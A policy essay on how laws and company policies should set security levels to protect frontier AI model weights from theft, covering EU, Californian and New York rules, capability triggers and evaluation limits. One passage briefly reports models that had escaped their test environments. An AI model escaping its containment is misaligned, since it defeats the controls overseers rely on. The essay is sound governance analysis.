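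Anthropic was probably right that it couldn't have kept a promise to stop the strongest states. It could still have promised the parts of SL4 it controlled, such as a date for ordering hardware or a limit on the number of people with access. Instead it publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it can change, and grades its own progress. Anthropic (2026) reports that by April 2026 it had launched its ambitious security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Starting these projects is useful, but outsiders can't tell from that which attackers the company can stop today.

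### Legal duties on weight security

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. It presumes a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

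Under the code, each company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to resist. These must include outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others the company expects. In setting the goal, the company must consider what its models can do now and what they will probably be able to do later. The goal has to cover states only if the company expects them to attack. A March 2025 draft set a minimum of SL3 on RAND's scale, but the final version doesn't use RAND's levels.

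A leading American developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect states to attack. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, put some state attackers outside the scope of its safeguards. The European Commission could ask how a company can expect an attacker and still leave it out of its security goal. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far more than SL4 would cost if the figure in the invented example is about right.

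The code also exempts models that are less capable than one anybody can download. This is consistent with the premise that a theft must add harm, but a model that is weaker overall can still be better at one dangerous task.

The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That phrase covers both foreign intelligence services and careless employees, but the law doesn't specify how strong the protection against either must be. Companies must follow their own frameworks and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

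SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign state copied a model and used it quietly for research, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. California might therefore not learn of the thefts that most help a rival gain a lead, even when the developer has discovered them.

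New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". The governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, which relies on published frameworks. The RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

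These laws rely on companies' own documents, so it matters which document a company offers. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements in separate documents when those requirements differ from its scaling policy, so the policy's advice about SL4 is not a legal promise. OpenAI also has a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for the European code and California's law and which overlaps with its Preparedness Framework.

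OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers of risk for both hacking and weapons, and the top tiers closely follow its Critical thresholds. Its security section describes one programme for all its frontier models, with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access to unreleased weights. These controls are sensible, but a reader can't tell from the list whether they would stop an OC3 or OC4 attacker.

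Congress has not passed a general law on the security of AI weights. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security requirements for AI that contractors develop or host for it, giving priority to highly capable systems that are likely to interest attackers. This comes close to a capability trigger, but it applies only to Pentagon contractors.

Recent federal proposals focus more on testing and the pace of AI development than on theft. Amodei proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. None of the proposal's five principles specifically addresses the security of model weights. In October, OpenAI proposed that governments require both developers and the companies that host models to secure the systems they control.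 It presented this mainly as a lesson from models that had escaped their test environments.

One of Amodei's ideas could become a security trigger. As Johnson describes it, the government would block developers from training or releasing new models until they had matching safeguards, and a federal centre for AI standards would decide when a pause was justified. If "matching safeguards" included protection against theft by states, a company could not train a more capable model until it had secured its previous one. The law would have to state this requirement explicitly, because OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how easily a company can meet an unwritten standard.

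None of the European, Californian or New York rules requires companies to protect a model against leading state attackers once it reaches a particular capability. The European code comes closest, because it requires each company to consider both its models' abilities and its likely attackers.

### Enforcing a security standard

A legal standard also needs someone to check compliance and a penalty for failing to comply. In their RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues sketched two schemes that suggest different ways to provide both. If companies must register large training runs, a regulator can inspect them and stop any run that lacks the required protection. If the standard applies only to models the government uses, officials can enforce it through contracts, and a company that doesn't comply loses the government as a customer.

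The contract model is quicker to set up because it needs little new law, and the Pentagon already has a version of it. Under its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors, companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves. Government staff assess those that handle the most important unclassified information, using requirements designed to protect against state hackers. But a leading developer may refuse or lose government work and still have weights worth stealing, as Anthropic's dispute with the military in 2026 shows.

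Regulation would cover such a company, though the regulator would need staff who understand both AI and espionage. Anthropic favours having third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. In the shorter term, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies do this voluntarily. Anthropic's own policy commits it to a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the procedures worked, and a company could follow every security procedure and still have its model weights stolen.

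Evaluators with inside access could provide better evidence. Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. Giving evaluators similar access to Anthropic's security systems could address the company's complaint that RAND rated it from outside. These evaluators would also gain access to sensitive information, so Anthropic would have to vet them as carefully as its own employees.

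A regulator can test security as well as review paperwork, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American nuclear power plants. The commission defines the attackers that each plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and help from insiders, and keeps the details secret. At least once every three years, it sends a trained team to stage a mock attack on each plant. An AI regulator could do the same, with former intelligence officers as the attackers and dummy weights as the target, and could make the attackers stronger as the models being protected became more capable.

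The commission's rules also don't require a plant's owner to build defences specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else, because that is the government's job. AI companies can't leave defence to the government so easily, since a spy can copy a file without crossing a border that soldiers guard. But RAND thinks companies will probably need government help to reach SL5, so a law could divide responsibility in a similar way. It could require developers to reach SL4 at their own expense, and make the government responsible for vetting, threat intelligence and secure facilities beyond that.

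## Writing one rule for a model with many capabilities

A thief can't copy a model's hacking skill and leave its knowledge of biology behind. One set of weights holds every ability, so a state that steals a model to speed up AI research also gets whatever the model knows about pathogens. The most demanding trigger that a model has met therefore determines the security of the whole file:

**Required level = the highest level called for by any trigger the model has met**

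Product filters don't lower this level, because they are not part of the weights. A developer that wanted looser security for one version would have to train a separate model that never learned the dangerous skill.

Which triggers matter in practice depends on the order in which a developer's models cross them. Suppose a model requires SL3 if it can help with known weapons, SL4 if it can help with novel weapons or hack hardened systems unaided, and SL5 if it can automate AI research.

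| Order of crossing | After the first | After the second | After the third | After the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, hacking, novel weapons, AI research | SL3 | SL4 | SL4 | SL5 |
| Known weapons, novel weapons, hacking, AI research | SL3 | SL4 | SL4 | SL5 |
| Known weapons, AI research, hacking, novel weapons | SL3 | SL5 | SL5 | SL5 |
| AI research, then the others in any order | SL5 | SL5 | SL5 | SL5 |

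Crossing a threshold changes the required security level only if the model hasn't already crossed another that requires at least as much. In the top row, whether the model can replace a weapons expert doesn't affect how the developer must guard the weights. The developer still needs the answer to design its product filters and to know which level applies if the requirement for hacking ends.

OpenAI's Astra reached Critical for cyber ability while still below High for AI self-improvement. At Anthropic, AI research came first. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 both for that threshold and for novel weapons, so the argument over whether Mythos 5.2 can replace weapons experts now matters much less for weight security.

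Anthropic's announcement concerns the company's pace of progress rather than one model, so it does not identify which model file to protect. A sensible reading would cover every model that does a substantial share of the research, and each successor from the start of its training.

### Three ways to combine triggers

In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum still considered it an open question how to use different thresholds together. Company policies mostly treat each capability separately.

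The simplest rule raises security as soon as a model meets any one trigger. It works best for a model with uneven capabilities, such as Astra, whose hacking ability would justify SL4 even if it had no biology capability. Averaging Astra's capabilities would make it look less alarming. The rule works badly for a model that falls just short of every threshold. It also produces more false alarms as the list of triggers grows. If a developer tests for four capabilities that a model lacks, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly detecting the capability, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent.

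Another design adds up the harms from several moderate capabilities, as in the earlier case of a model useful in twenty fields. Suppose a theft would add $400 million of harm through AI research, $350 million through hacking and $300 million through weapons. The total is $1.05 billion, just over the $1 billion at which SL4 pays for itself in the invented example. Adding is right here because the developer pays for SL4 once and prevents all three harms.

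But the harms may not be independent. If the figures for AI research and hacking each assume that the state uses all its spare chips for that purpose, the state can't do both. It could do at most $400 million of harm with those chips. Weapons research needs few chips, so the state could do that as well, but the total would be $700 million, which is too little. A system that awards points for test scores would make the error worse, because skill at writing software raises a model's scores for both hacking and AI research. A good coding assistant could get enough points for SL4 without offering a state anything new.

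A developer or government could also keep a list of triggers but override it with a general judgement of strategic value. This suits the submarine-finding model described earlier, which no list of dangers would include. It works badly for ordinary leading models because the developer can't predict what officials will decide, as with the sudden American order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A company could also abuse the override to exempt a model that had plainly met a trigger.

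A workable rule could combine all three designs. Any single trigger would raise the level of protection. The developer would add up harms only for a model close to at least two thresholds, using estimates of damage instead of points. An override could only raise the level, and would expire after a year unless whoever issued it gave new reasons in writing.

### Acting on proof or on suspicion

A rule could require action once a developer has shown that a model has a capability, or as soon as the developer can't rule it out. Anthropic's 2025 policy was close to the second, more cautious rule. The company could deploy or even store a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI likewise paused work on Astra when it couldn't rule out Critical ability.

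A rule that applies when nobody can rule out a capability can take effect months earlier than one that requires proof. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the research threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. That uncertainty would have been enough to trigger the first kind of rule in July, but not the second.

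If an alarm proves false, the developer has paid for protection it didn't need and slowed its own research, but it can relax the restrictions, whereas a late alarm may come after a state already has the weights. In the invented example, SL4 is worth paying for if the probability that the capability is real, multiplied by the extra harm a theft would cause if it is, exceeds the same $1 billion.

| Added harm per theft if the capability is real | Probability at which SL4 pays for itself |
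|---|---|
| $1.1 billion | 91% |
| $2 billion | 50% |
| $5 billion | 20% |
| $20 billion | 5% |

If "shown" means at least 90 per cent confidence, waiting for proof makes sense only when the harm barely exceeds the break-even point. Acting on "cannot rule out" makes sense when the harm is $20 billion or more, if the phrase means that a 5 per cent chance remains. A good rule would therefore require less evidence for the capabilities that could do the most damage, such as automated AI research or help with a pandemic weapon.

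False alarms have another drawback that the table leaves out. A company may abandon a rule that keeps imposing SL4 on weak evidence. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow.

Separating preparation from full protection, as with the warning levels for biological weapons, reduces this problem. Suppose that each theft would add $2 billion of harm, and that SL4 would prevent one theft every two years at a cost of $500 million a year. If the capability is real, SL4 has a net benefit of $500 million a year, so having it in force two years sooner is worth $1 billion. If ordering hardware and vetting staff early costs $100 million and gains those two years, it is worthwhile when the probability that the capability is real is above 10 per cent, while SL4 itself is worthwhile only above 50 per cent. A developer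 that put the probability at 30 per cent should order the hardware but not yet restrict its researchers.

### When tests stop working

Estimating such a probability requires tests that can still tell models apart. A test can't do this once it is saturated, meaning that leading models score near the maximum. When every test for a capability is saturated, the developer can neither rule the capability out nor show that the model has it, as Anthropic found with biology. Protection is then triggered for every leading model if the rule is "cannot rule out" and for none if the rule is "shown".

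Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and says it has applied the stronger safeguards in such cases as a precaution. The zone grew during 2026. In February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that models had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy.

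The remaining evidence included a survey of Anthropic's staff on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR noted that one respondent had never directly put the chance below half. Staff know the models well, but SL4 would disrupt their work, so their opinions are weak evidence for deciding whether to impose it. Axios reported that by August, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure in public models generally.

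Anthropic promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, which let it act without having to determine whether each model had crossed the threshold. Developers could similarly name an older model and start preparing for SL4 once a new one is clearly more capable. Such an improvement would be too weak a reason to impose SL4 in full, because almost every new leading model would qualify.

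A safety margin is another way to deal with uncertainty. The European code of practice requires companies to set measurable thresholds and add margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that might fail, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. Anthropic's early policy set its margin at a sixfold gain in effective computing power. At the rates in Anthropic's example, that gain takes about ten months at the ordinary pace of progress and five at the doubled pace. A margin measured in computing power therefore gives less warning when progress is faster. A margin measured in months, and at least as long as SL4 takes to prepare, would avoid this problem.

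A measurable threshold can still measure the wrong thing. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI's 2025 policy required its models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider could easily check this threshold, but it measures how often a model refuses, and a thief can train the model to stop refusing.

### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic's policy lets it treat the research threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. Its November announcement relied on expectations about future models and on its overall pace. A day earlier, the company had said that it didn't think Mythos 5.2 itself met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner considers the two statements compatible, because the earlier one was about a single model and the announcement was about where the research is heading.

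Forecasts are a suitable trigger for weight security because SL4 takes so long to prepare. Anthropic has told investors that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026).

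But outsiders can't check this forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and it removed its forecasts from the public version of METR's assessment. It also told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. A forecast alone doesn't commit a company to any response, so the rule should pair each forecast with an action and a deadline, such as ordering SL4 hardware within three months.

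### Triggers based on use

A developer could also avoid relying on saturated tests by basing a trigger on how it uses a model, such as whether the model does most of a laboratory's research. One of Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds already covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Neither provision requires stronger protection against theft, but a rule on weight security could use similar wording.

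Some kinds of use are easier to observe than capabilities. Logs can record which model started an experiment, how much chip time the experiment used and whether a person approved it. Heavy use is also good evidence of ability, since a company is unlikely to hand over its research to a model that can't do it.

The share of research that a model does is much harder to measure, and Anthropic's own estimate relies on its models' ratings. The amount of code is a poor substitute. A reader who responded to Kwa's calculation said they could test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before. Even people with inside access may be unable to determine the share. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had more than one plausible interpretation.

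A use-based trigger should depend on permissions and chip time, which a developer can count, rather than on how much the model has achieved. For instance, a developer might have to reach SL4 before letting a model use more than a tenth of the developer's research chips for experiments that no person has approved. The developer decides when to grant that permission, so it would know in advance when it needs SL4. The developer could still cheat by having staff approve every experiment without reviewing it, and an auditor would have to check for that.

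The main weakness of basing the required security level on how a developer uses its model is that a thief can ignore the developer's limits. A cautious company might keep people in charge of every experiment, but a state could steal the weights and run the model without supervision. A rule should therefore let heavy use by the developer raise the required level without ever letting light use lower it.

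Measuring a company's pace of progress has a similar weakness. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its research threshold so that a steady pace doesn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. If the pace stayed constant with AI but would have halved without it, Anthropic would not meet the threshold, even though AI had made its research twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. A state with enough chips might get much of the same benefit from stolen weights. The revision is reasonable for the threshold's purpose, which is to detect AI that improves itself faster and faster, but it can understate what a thief would gain.

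### When a requirement should end

If the protection requirement had no end date, a developer would have to guard every model it ever trained at the highest level that model once needed. This would include models it never released. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions of models it doesn't intend to release. Deleting unneeded copies would be cheaper than guarding them and would prevent theft more reliably.

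The best reason to end a requirement is that anyone can download a model with the same capability. The developer should compare the two models on the capability that triggered the requirement, after removing refusals from both. If the open-weight model matches, that trigger no longer applies, and the required level becomes the highest one set by the remaining triggers. For example, a model that needs SL4 for both hacking and novel weapons would stay at SL4 after an open-weight model matched its hacking. It would drop to SL3 only after an open-weight model also matched its help with novel weapons, and only if no other trigger required SL4.

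Once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw every copy, so the case for ending the requirement won't weaken later. A closed model at another company doesn't justify ending the requirement, since that company may guard it well.

The people who want looser security for a model should not be the only ones comparing it with other developers' models. Anthropic's policy requires explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed with a risky model. A decision to reduce a model's security relies on the same kind of comparison, so it should need the same approval.

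A developer should not reduce a model's security just because the model is old. Better tools can make an old model more capable than it was when the developer first tested it, and its weights may reveal methods that the developer still uses. If the developer built its newest model by training the old one further, a thief could start from the old weights and try to repeat that training. The developer should therefore retest an old model with current tools before moving it out of SL4. It should also put the less protected copy on a separate network, so that an attacker who breaks in there doesn't get closer to the newer weights.

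Sometimes a trigger turns out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify its ASL-3 standard. It kept the ability as an early-warning checkpoint that prompts more tests and faster preparation.

A company may have good reasons to reword a threshold, but it may also be tempted to reword one that a model is about to cross. Anthropic changed its research threshold in April and July 2026 and its novel-weapons threshold in May. A rule could remove this temptation by applying a looser definition only to models whose training starts after the change, and a stricter definition to every model immediately.
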